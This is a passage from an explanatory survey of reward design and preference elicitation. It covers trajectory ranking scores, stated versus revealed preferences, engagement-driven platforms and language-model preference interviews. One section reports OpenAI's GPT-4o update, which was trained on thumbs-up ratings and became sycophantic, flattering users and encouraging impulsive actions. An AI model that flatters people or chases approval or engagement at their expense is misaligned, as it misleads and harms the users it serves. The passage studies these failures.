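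In general, how serious this is depends on the error. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small bias chosen by an adversary can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better models of designers reliably lead to better inferences.

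When two sources of evidence conflict, at least one model is probably wrong. The divide-and-conquer method doesn't account for this when it multiplies likelihoods. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) proposes that the system instead spread its belief over a wider range of rewards. This makes the agent more cautious but less able to use what it has learned.

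None of this helps if the true objective is missing from the list of candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they warn that these would fail if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square. Pure yellow on a screen is red plus green, so if the yellow target is worth 10 and green grass is worth −2, red lava must be worth 12. No candidate that values the target and grass correctly can therefore penalise lava.

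Bayes' rule doesn't reveal when the designer's true objective is missing from the candidates, because it only redistributes belief among them. Mindermann and colleagues gave their simulated designer an objective in which features interacted, but let the system consider only weighted sums. The system became nearly certain of its answer, which would give a robot no reason to be cautious, yet it still had high regret in new environments.

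### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A person can also check a reward by ranking some trajectories herself and comparing her ranking with the one the reward produces. This requires no model of how she makes mistakes and no training of an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, using tau-b, a version of the Kendall correlation that allows for ties:

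score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1, when the reward completely reverses the person's order, to 1, when the two orders match.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a car. A successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a gamble that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The gamble therefore ranks above staying parked under this reward, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

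A larger crash penalty puts this pair in the right order. At −90 the gamble ties with staying parked and the score rises to 5/√30, or about 0.91, and at −91 the score reaches 1. But the reward still values a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred at about 9, far above staying parked, and the perfect score is no evidence that anyone would accept that risk. Checking that would require the person to rank that gamble too.

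The coefficient compares returns, so it can expose the mistake of scoring states one at a time. It also stays the same when the reward changes in ways that should not matter, such as doubling every reward. One kind of reward shaping gives each state s a "potential" Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless trajectory, these additions change the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state s₀. Muslimani and colleagues prove that such additions never change the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair start in the same state.

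Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners in the Hungry-Thirsty task. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose which of two reward functions fitted it better. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. The researchers report that the score raised the success rate by 41% and made the workload 1.5 times lower, and 82% of participants found the information most useful when it included the score. Participants also tended to decide faster with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant and does not account for the time needed to produce a ranking.

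The test favoured the score. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, one reward left its agents hungry for nearly the whole episode. The study shows that a score based on a perfect ranking helps people recognise a broken reward. Without the score, more than half of them did no better than chance.

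### Tuning and learning rewards with the score

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task. Eleven practitioners chose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips by eye. After each change of weights, everyone saw the return of each clip, and six participants also saw the score. The agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported about 30% less workload, though they still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

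With so few people, the averages conceal wide variation. In the group without the score, four rewards never got the lander onto the pad and one did so 99% of the time. Across both groups, all three rewards that scored below 0.5 failed completely, while the eight that scored above 0.6 had success rates from 0 to 100%. The lander never landed on the pad with a reward that scored 0.68, but always did with one that scored 0.62. A low score looks like a good reason to reject a reward, but a fairly high one doesn't show that the reward works. The coefficient counts every pair equally, whereas training searches for the behaviour that earns the highest return, which may be one that nobody has ranked.

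So much manual tuning led the researchers to have a program learn the weights. The coefficient changes in jumps as pairs swap order, which gives a training algorithm no direction to move in, so they replaced the count with a smooth version called Soft-TAC. For each pair, the loss is

1 − y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if she preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. The main difference from the usual loss for reward models is in how it treats labels that the model strongly contradicts. With α at 1, if the model puts the wrong trajectory ahead by 5, the usual loss is about 5, and at 10 it is about 10. The Soft-TAC loss is already close to its maximum of 2 at a gap of 5, so the training nearly stops trying to fit that label. This is useful if the label is a mistake, but the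 training would also give up on a sincere judgement that the reward's features can't express.

In Lunar Lander, agents trained on the learned rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with the usual loss, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents trained on the game's standard reward landed there 100% of the time. In two simulated robot tasks, Soft-TAC did about as well as the usual loss or slightly better. The clearest gain was in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where agents trained for speed lapped in 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with the usual loss. The labels for that test came automatically from lap times. For aggressive and timid driving, people ranked the videos, and the two sets of rewards produced clearly different drivers.

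### Which trajectories to rank

Any score depends on the trajectories used to compute it. If they all show similar behaviour, a reward can match a person's ranking perfectly and still be badly wrong about other behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different behaviours, and for the Hungry-Thirsty study they used trajectories from agents at several stages of training. For 54 reward functions, they also compared scores based on 12 trajectories with scores based on 1,200. The Kendall correlation was 0.83, which means that, ignoring ties, the two sets of scores put about 91% of pairs of rewards in the same order. With 25 trajectories instead of 12, the correlation was 0.93.

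A dozen comparisons may be enough for a small grid with four possible rewards per step, but racing needed far more. Ma and colleagues checked the filter in their Gran Turismo system and found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict well above chance which rewards would produce the preferred agents. Their system had collected at most 40, so they concluded that the filter had probably contributed little to their results.

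In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used 500 trajectories to score rewards that a language model wrote for setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin and controlling traffic. Even when the model was given a description prepared from the true reward's code, its rewards scored 0.21 or less for three of the six objectives. These scores could be too high, because the trajectories came from agents being trained on the true reward and may not include the strange behaviour that a flawed reward would encourage.

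Collecting varied trajectories can be dangerous when the bad ones involve patients or traffic, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use invented outcomes instead. A language model proposes a few features, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown. Their system then makes up totals for each feature and asks which outcome is better. When another language model answered from a realistic written description, the method raised the score for one insulin objective from 0.27 to 0.85 but lowered the score for one traffic objective from 0.27 to about zero. No person answered any of the questions, and some of the invented outcomes may be physically impossible, so it is still unclear whether people could judge them sensibly.

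## What people say they want and what they choose

When a person ranks trajectories or picks between two outcomes, her choices reveal her preferences. Designers can also use the preferences she states, which often differ from those her choices reveal.

Statements can cover situations that nobody has observed. A traveller who has never had to change airports between flights can tell her agent not to book such a trip, although her past bookings would not reveal that preference. Statements can also be more exact than choices. In the earlier flight example, a traveller who buys the $210 ticket instead of the $180 one pays $30 to avoid 17 extra hours of waiting. Her choice shows only that she values an hour at more than about $1.76, but she could have told the agent that an hour is worth $10 to her. More generally, Ellis and Huang (2026) point out in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that a statement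 can be as precise as the speaker likes, while a limited number of choices usually fits many different preferences.

People can choose between options without being good at describing what they want. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's taste can be put into words. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including software changes that maintainers accepted, papers that won prizes and jokes that readers voted for. They compared models that learned directly from the texts with models that used only written criteria and automatic checks. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the second group captured at least 85% of the preference that the first group could predict, compared with between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review.

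Language models used thousands of labelled examples to search for these criteria, so a person describing her own taste from memory would probably capture less. But most of these judgements came from groups, and the criteria tended to miss more when more people took part, so one person's taste may be easier to describe than a community's.

### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang compared what people say they want with what they choose in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and they had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. They then chose between the lotteries in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents'. Each participant's bonus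 came from one randomly drawn decision, which could be an agent's, so a poor prompt could cost them money.

For each participant, the researchers ran two agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 earlier choices and correctly predicted 74% of the later ones. The other received the prompt and predicted 71%. The difference is statistically clear but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. An agent given no information about the participant predicted 65%, so the choices added nine points and the prompt added six.

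Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose unusual attitudes to risk. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy to only 68%. Almost everyone answers such questions the same way, so the answers reveal little about the individual.

The researchers also had Claude write a prompt for each participant, using that participant's 13 choices and the same instructions. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own, and agents that received them predicted 73% of the later choices. This closed most of the gap, and Ellis and Huang conclude that the participants had trouble putting their preferences into words. But Claude based its prompts on the choices, so the result shows that text can carry the information in 13 choices. It doesn't show whether the participants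 could have written such prompts with more time or help. The main results held when the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's prompts did no better than the participants' own.

Written prompts did worst for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory, the standard economic account in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Under this theory, people who prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40 should keep the same preference when both probabilities are divided by four, but many of them would rather have a 20% chance of $40 than a 25% chance of $30. The experiment could detect up to four such reversals per participant. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. With each additional reversal, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the agent given the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the agent given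 the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show reversals have more to explain, because they would have to describe how they treat probabilities as well as how much they value money.

Participants had to decide whether an agent should receive the choices or the prompt. The choices worked better for 46% of participants and the prompt for 28%, with the rest tied. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the better agent for themselves, which is not significantly better than a coin toss. With roughly 195 people in that group, the true figure could be anywhere from about 49% to 63%. Most participants (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the poor picks came from misjudging the agents.

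The scoring may favour choice data, because an agent gets a point only when it picks what the person picks. Suppose a participant's prompt says to avoid any risk of winning nothing, and she overlooks that risk in three of the 13 new pairs. An agent that follows her prompt perfectly scores 10 out of 13, or 77%, even though she might prefer its decisions to her own. If she had made the same mistake in the earlier pairs, an agent that copied her choices would get credit for repeating it. The new lotteries were also close variants of the old ones, so the test barely measured the main advantage of statements, which is that they can cover unfamiliar situations. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when she is impatient or wants to make a good impression.

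### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people with ties to 75 countries what they wanted from a language model, then had them rate models' answers. Participants first used sliders to show how important various attributes were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held about six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Afterwards, participants rated their favourite answer on the attributes from the survey, said how much each attribute had mattered to their choice, and commented in their own words.

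Kirk and colleagues found that these reasons correlated only weakly with the priorities people had stated in the survey. One cause may be that nearly everyone rated some attributes as highly important, so those ratings couldn't predict much about how people's reasons differed. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all received average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the same data to ask what people actually reward. They analysed 29,347 answers to opening messages, rated by 1,396 participants. Since each participant had rated several answers to the same message, the researchers could compare answers within a conversation, which removes differences between generous and harsh raters. Their model is roughly

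rating = conversation average + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

where each x is a feature of the answer and each w is the weight that ratings give it. The full model also adjusts for which language model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

A program calculated the 12 features from the text. Seven were meant to represent attributes in the survey. For "factual and informative", the program counted numbers and capitalised words. For safety, it counted cautionary phrases, and for helpfulness, it measured how close the answer was in meaning to the user's message. The other five were properties the survey had left out, such as length, lists and headings, and refusals.

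Length had the strongest association with ratings. When an answer was one standard deviation longer than usual for its conversation, its rating was 5.6 points higher. The corresponding figure was 3.7 points for closeness to the message and almost zero for cautionary phrases. Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so these results don't show that people want long answers. At that length, a few more words may provide more information.

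Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who call an attribute important also reward it more. They let each weight vary with stated importance:

w = β + γ × importance

Importance here means how highly a person rated an attribute relative to their other priorities, measured in standard deviations. For helpfulness, γ was 0.69, so a person who scored one standard deviation higher than another on the importance of helpfulness gave closeness to the message about 0.69 points more weight. The average weight was 3.7. This was one of the clearer results, but it was not significant after correcting for testing seven attributes. The average γ across all seven was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so stated priorities did not detectably predict what people rewarded.

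The result changed when the researchers replaced word counts with the average score that other participants had given the model behind each answer. An answer's creativity score, for instance, was now based on how creative other people had found that model. The average γ was then 0.93, meaning that people who gave an attribute high priority tended to favour models that others perceived as strong on it. When the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong attributes, the average fell to −0.06, so the link was not just a general liking for good models.

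Even 0.93 points is a small effect on a scale of 1 to 100. In a typical conversation, the best and worst ratings were 52 points apart.

### Poor self-knowledge or poor measurement

When people's stated priorities fail to predict their ratings, they may not know what drives their own judgements. Chen and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's classic argument that people explain their judgements with plausible theories about what should have mattered. People can even justify choices they never made. But the mismatch may also arise because the researchers measured the wrong thing.

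Poor measurement seems the better explanation for the result of 0.09. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer, so someone could correctly say she cares about facts without preferring answers that scored high on that count. When the measure was based on what people perceived, their stated priorities did predict their ratings.

Some of that improvement may be statistical. An average over many raters is less noisy than a feature of one short text, and noise hides real relationships. Chen and colleagues tried an intermediate measure that combined all 12 text features to predict people's perceptions. Its average γ was 0.42, but a direct comparison could not clearly distinguish it from either of the other measures. The scores for different attributes were also very similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.92, which makes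 it hard to tell a preference for factual models from a preference for helpful ones.

The 0.93 doesn't show that people know themselves well, either. Longer answers also seemed more factual to people. Someone who sincerely wants facts could prefer the answer that seems more factual while judging that partly by length. Her stated priority would then describe what she wants more accurately than her rating does. A reward model fitted to such ratings could learn to favour length.

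When participants said something more specific, their words predicted their ratings better. Chen and colleagues searched the written comments for requests about length. Their results imply that someone who had asked for shorter answers in half of her other conversations, and never for longer ones, would give length about three points less weight than someone who had made no such requests. The average weight was 5.6. The association was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. The survey priorities added no detectable information about how people weighted length relative to other things. The search rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader identified, so these results mostly concern people who asked bluntly.

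None of this did much to predict which answer a particular person would prefer. A model with no personal information put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding the written comments, the most useful personal information, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770. A better model of what people in general prefer raised it by 1.11 points. Using the participant's ratings from other conversations to estimate personal weights didn't help.

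The apparent conflict with Ellis and Huang, whose agents gained nine points from 13 choices, may come from differences in the data. Their participants all faced similar problems, many designed to distinguish attitudes to risk, while PRISM participants held a median of six conversations on topics they picked themselves. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, and the two estimates correlated at only 0.02. In simulations where people had stable differences as large as the data suggested, the correlation was still no higher than about 0.04. People may well differ in lasting ways that six conversations are too few to reveal, although PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 of the same people, also found only marginal gains from training on individuals' preferences.

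### Sixty readers

Choice data might have a clearer advantage over survey answers when each person makes more choices. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people completed a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then chose between passages of about 150 words in 100 pairs. The readers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. A language model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The best method that used survey answers to distinguish readers reached about 62% to 63%.

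The 75.8% is probably too high. The researchers tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. Each test had only ten pairs, so luck could greatly affect the score. A model that guessed at random, independently after each round, would average about 74% under this rule. In real training, successive rounds give similar results, so picking the best one inflates the score less, but this could still account for much of the apparent advantage of choices.

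The study's simpler methods, which did not select the best result in this way, nearly tied. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, predicted about 62% when fitted to a reader's own choices. OpenAI's o4-mini predicted 61% whether it used only survey answers and demographic details or a written profile based on the reader's 90 choices.

Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what matters in a short passage, that 60 people may be too few to learn how survey answers relate to choices, or that the answers may contradict the choices. The questions covered topics such as favourite genres, hours spent reading and how important a gripping plot is. A 150-word passage has hardly any plot, so this comparison has much the same measurement problem as the word counts in PRISM.

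### When choices mislead

Each of these studies treats choices as the correct answer and scores other information by how well it predicts those choices. But people sometimes choose things they don't want. The lecture in the RLHF Book traces this objection to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different, and to Albert Hirschman, who pointed out that people have preferences about their preferences; a smoker, for example, may wish she did not want cigarettes.

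*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2024) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. The paper presents a mathematical model of an online platform that makes the host's mistake. The platform's operators want only to benefit users, but they can observe only how long people stay.

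In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. She watches a series of items, each worth v on average to her reflective self for as long as she remains interested. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, she is still interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Only when it doesn't can her reflective self stop. Her average benefit from a visit and the average number of items she watches are then

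benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when she is interested, and the second covers the items she watches after losing interest. She loses W on each of those items.

Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
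| More compulsive | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The platform can lengthen the average visit from two items to five by offering content that stays interesting or content that is hard to stop watching. It records the same visit lengths either way, but the user benefits ten times as much from the interesting content. If the platform keeps making its content more compulsive, visits grow longer until p passes 0.8. Beyond that point, her reflective self expects every visit to leave her worse off, so she quits.

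Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest possible benefit when no content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly equal value. They assume in their model that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones. Someone who planned to watch for ten minutes and then happily watched for an hour might disagree that the plan was what they really wanted.

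Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for a gap between what Twitter users say they want and what they choose. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One set contained the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent on a tweet. The other contained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

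The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that this kind of ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so users' behaviour seemed to favour it. But when asked, readers did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets to those in the newest-first set.

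Milli and colleagues then ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content but may have shown users more of what they already agreed with. That could be bad for public debate, but the ranking isn't clearly wrong about what users want.

Milli and colleagues call these answers stated preferences, but they are judgements of particular tweets, so they are more like PRISM's ratings than a survey of general priorities. They differ from engagement data because the user stopped to consider whether she wanted the tweet. The results therefore favour reflective judgements over impulsive behaviour, but they don't show that general statements would have been any better.

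### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It had trained the updated model partly on what users approved of, but users found that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update on April 28.

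The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI already combined several rewards in training, and it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives an honest answer 7 and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs reward gives them 4 and 9. If the thumbs reward makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 6.7 to 5.4. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 5.8. The ranking flips when the share passes about 29%, even though the scores from each reward stay the same.

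OpenAI tried the new model with a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's written guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It had used users' approval both as a reward in training and as a test of the result, so the test was poorly suited to catching a fault that came from the reward.

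In its early assessment, OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined, including some to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. But OpenAI did say that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Although pressing a button is more deliberate than lingering on a tweet, it still records how an answer felt at the time, not how the advice turned out. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

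### When to trust each source

Choices deserve more weight when the person has time to think, can see what matters about the options, and will want the system to handle similar cases later. The lottery experiment met these conditions fairly well, and two informative choices were as useful as a written prompt. Choices are also better for learning about qualities that people recognise but struggle to describe, such as a pleasing prose style, although someone may need to make dozens of choices before a system can distinguish her taste from everyone else's.

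Statements deserve more weight for firm limits and for situations that have not come up yet. They also work well when they name something specific the person can observe. "Keep it short" was more informative about PRISM participants' ratings of length than their general priorities were. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would do better to ask about length than to infer it from how much people value helpfulness. If someone asks a video app to stop at eleven and then keeps watching until one, the request is probably better evidence of what they want than their viewing time. The request isn't conclusive, because people are sometimes glad they broke a resolution.

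A system that uses both sources needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. Ellis and Huang gave agents a participant's choices and prompt together and looked at the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%, so how much an instruction counts can depend on which model a person uses. Letting people choose which source the agent follows may not help much, because the participants were poor at predicting which would serve them better.

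A developer could test how well people's statements and their past choices each predict a set of held-back choices, then keep the better predictor. This is reasonable for lotteries, but where people act on impulse, it would select the source that best predicts the impulse. A better test in such cases is to ask people later whether they are glad of what they got. If a purchase can't be undone, the agent needs to ask beforehand. For example, if a traveller requests the cheapest flight but has paid $30 more before to avoid a long layover, the agent can point this out and ask whether she would do so again.

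## Language models that interview people about their preferences

An agent must already suspect that layovers matter to a traveller before it can ask whether she would pay $30 again to avoid a long one. For many preferences, the agent has no evidence to raise that suspicion, because the person has never written them down or had to act on them. A language model can look for these preferences by interviewing the person and basing each question on her answers so far.

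The system starts with a guess about what the person wants, ideally several possible objectives with a probability for each. It asks a question and updates the probabilities based on the answer. It then uses the new probabilities to choose the next question, repeating this until no remaining question is worth the person's time.

### Expected information gain

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the traveller minds long layovers or whether she minds night flights. That leaves four possible objectives, which it considers equally likely. Entropy measures its uncertainty in bits:

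H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Four equally likely objectives give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and one certain objective gives 0. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, weighting each answer by its probability:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

"Do you mind long layovers?" splits the four equally likely objectives two and two. Either answer reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so the question gains 1 bit. "Would you take the cheapest flight whatever its layover and departure time?" splits them three and one, because she would say yes only if she minds neither long layovers nor night flights. A yes identifies her objective, but there is a 75% chance of a no, which leaves three objectives and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the question gains 0.81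 bits. Asking about layovers and then night flights always identifies her objective in two questions, while starting with the uneven question takes 2.25 on average.

People also make mistakes. If one answer in ten is wrong, a yes to the layover question leaves a 45% probability on each of the two objectives in which she minds layovers and 5% on each of the others. The expected information gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

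Information is useful to the agent only if it could change what the agent does. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a $180 ticket with a long layover and a $210 ticket with a short one. If the traveller values her waiting time at $10 an hour, the $180 ticket leaves her $140 worse off. If she doesn't mind waiting, the $210 ticket wastes $30. If both are equally likely, the agent should buy the $210 ticket, which has an expected loss of $15. A reliable answer about layovers would remove that loss, so it is worth $15 to her. If the agent is already 95% sure that she minds waiting, the answer is worth $1.50, and it may be better to stop asking. Asking about night flights would also give the agent 1 bit of information, but the answer is worth nothing if both flights leave at noon.

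Picking the most informative question each time can still produce a poor interview because, as *BED-LLM* (2025) points out, this method considers only the next answer. For example, asking whether a trip is for work may reveal little by itself but make later questions much better. Expected gain, which measures how informative a question is, does roughly match human judgement of single questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), an annotator compared 200 pairs of questions and picked the one with the higher expected gain in 153 pairs.

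### GATE and the first interviews by language models

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people without calculating any of these quantities. They told the model to ask whatever would reveal the most beyond what the person had already said. They called this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) and tried three types of question: invented cases for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open-ended questions, such as which online communities the person took part in and why.

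Each of the 388 participants was asked about one of three domains: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. A language model interviewed some of them for five minutes. Others had five minutes to write a description of their preferences, and in the article domain two more groups labelled existing articles. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used each person's transcript, description or labels to predict their answers.

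The main score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of a yes at 0.8 and the person said yes, the score was 0.8. Li and colleagues plotted the increase in this score over the five minutes and measured the area under the curve, which is larger when the score rises sooner. Suppose two interviews both raise the score by 0.10, but one does so steadily over the first minute and then stays level, while the other rises steadily over all five. Their areas are 0.45 and 0.25. Participants also rated the mental effort on a scale from 1 to 7.

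Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three domains, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. Across all question types, interviews beat descriptions in seven of ten comparisons. In the article domain, open-ended questions also clearly beat labelled examples. People generally found interviews less demanding than writing, especially when they only had to judge a case or say yes or no. For email addresses, written descriptions made predictions slightly worse than having no information, though this difference may be due to chance. But some people did misdescribe their own views. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

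Several of the same researchers then built OPEN, a system that adds the calculation GATE left out (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024, *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*). GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter in an article, such as whether it discusses science. A statistical model keeps a large set of possible weights for those features. It considers every comparison between two options with two features each and selects the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question with sample articles, and the statistical model updates the weights from the person's answer using the Bradley–Terry formula.

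About 40 people tested each version, all on news articles. OPEN's comparisons led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 generated. Given the same answers, the statistical model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. When participants ranked the ten features themselves, their rankings predicted their choices poorly, much like the stated priorities in PRISM. OPEN's weakness is that it can't learn from free text. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons of either kind. But they also drew complaints, including one from a participant who said the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

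### Reflective Verbal Reward Design

GATE and OPEN treat the interview mainly as a way to collect preferences. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, also use it to help people decide what they think. Their system asks a person to define a value, such as respectful behaviour by a simulated robot, in four steps:

1. The system sorts recorded trajectories into groups of similar ones and shows the most typical of each group. The person says whether the agent behaved respectfully and why.
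2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider. The person explains why each one does or doesn't matter.
3. If this has changed the person's idea of respect, they go back and revise their earlier judgements.
4. The model estimates how likely the person is to call each trajectory in a second collection respectful. The system asks about the one it is least sure of, adds the answer to the transcript and repeats until its uncertainty falls below a set threshold.

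The uncertainty is 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|. A trajectory with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, so the system would ask about the second one.

The transcript then serves as a reward model for that person, without further training. For each new trajectory, the language model receives the whole conversation, a description of the environment and the trajectory written in text characters. The reward is 1 if the model rates "respectful" as the more likely label and 0 otherwise.

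Blair and colleagues built the system on GPT-3.5 and tested it with people from the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 participants judged an agent that picks apples and collects garbage in a small orchard shared with three others. In the second, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. To save time, each participant could go through each loop only once. Participants then labelled 50 scenarios, 20 of which were used for testing.

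The comparison system chose examples the same way and also collected explanations, but left out the reflective dialogue. For respect, the reflective system scored 68% and the comparison system 59%, where guessing would score 50%. For the car, the scores were 65% and 53%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 4 to 27 points.

Ordinary neural networks trained on 30 labels per person gave mixed results. For respect, a network trained on one person's labels reached 59%, while a single network trained on everyone's labels reached 48%. This fits with how much the participants disagreed, as they used 12 different features to judge respect and only one pair used the same set. In the car study, where people agreed more, a network trained on one person's labels reached 79%, well above the reflective system.

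The system needed only four to six examples from each person, but it didn't save time. In the car study, the dialogue took over 18 minutes on average, while people labelled all 50 scenarios in about 12. At that rate, the 30 labels that produced the 79% result would take about seven minutes.

### Whether the questions plant the preference

Five participants in the respect study said in later interviews that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider their definition. An interview may therefore create the preference that it records. Someone who has never thought about garbage may start judging agents by it once the system mentions it. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so their labels could include criteria the system had suggested, which the reflective transcript would also contain. The nine-point gain may have come about because the dialogue drew out people's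 values, or because it changed the labels used in the test. The longer transcript may also have given the model more information.

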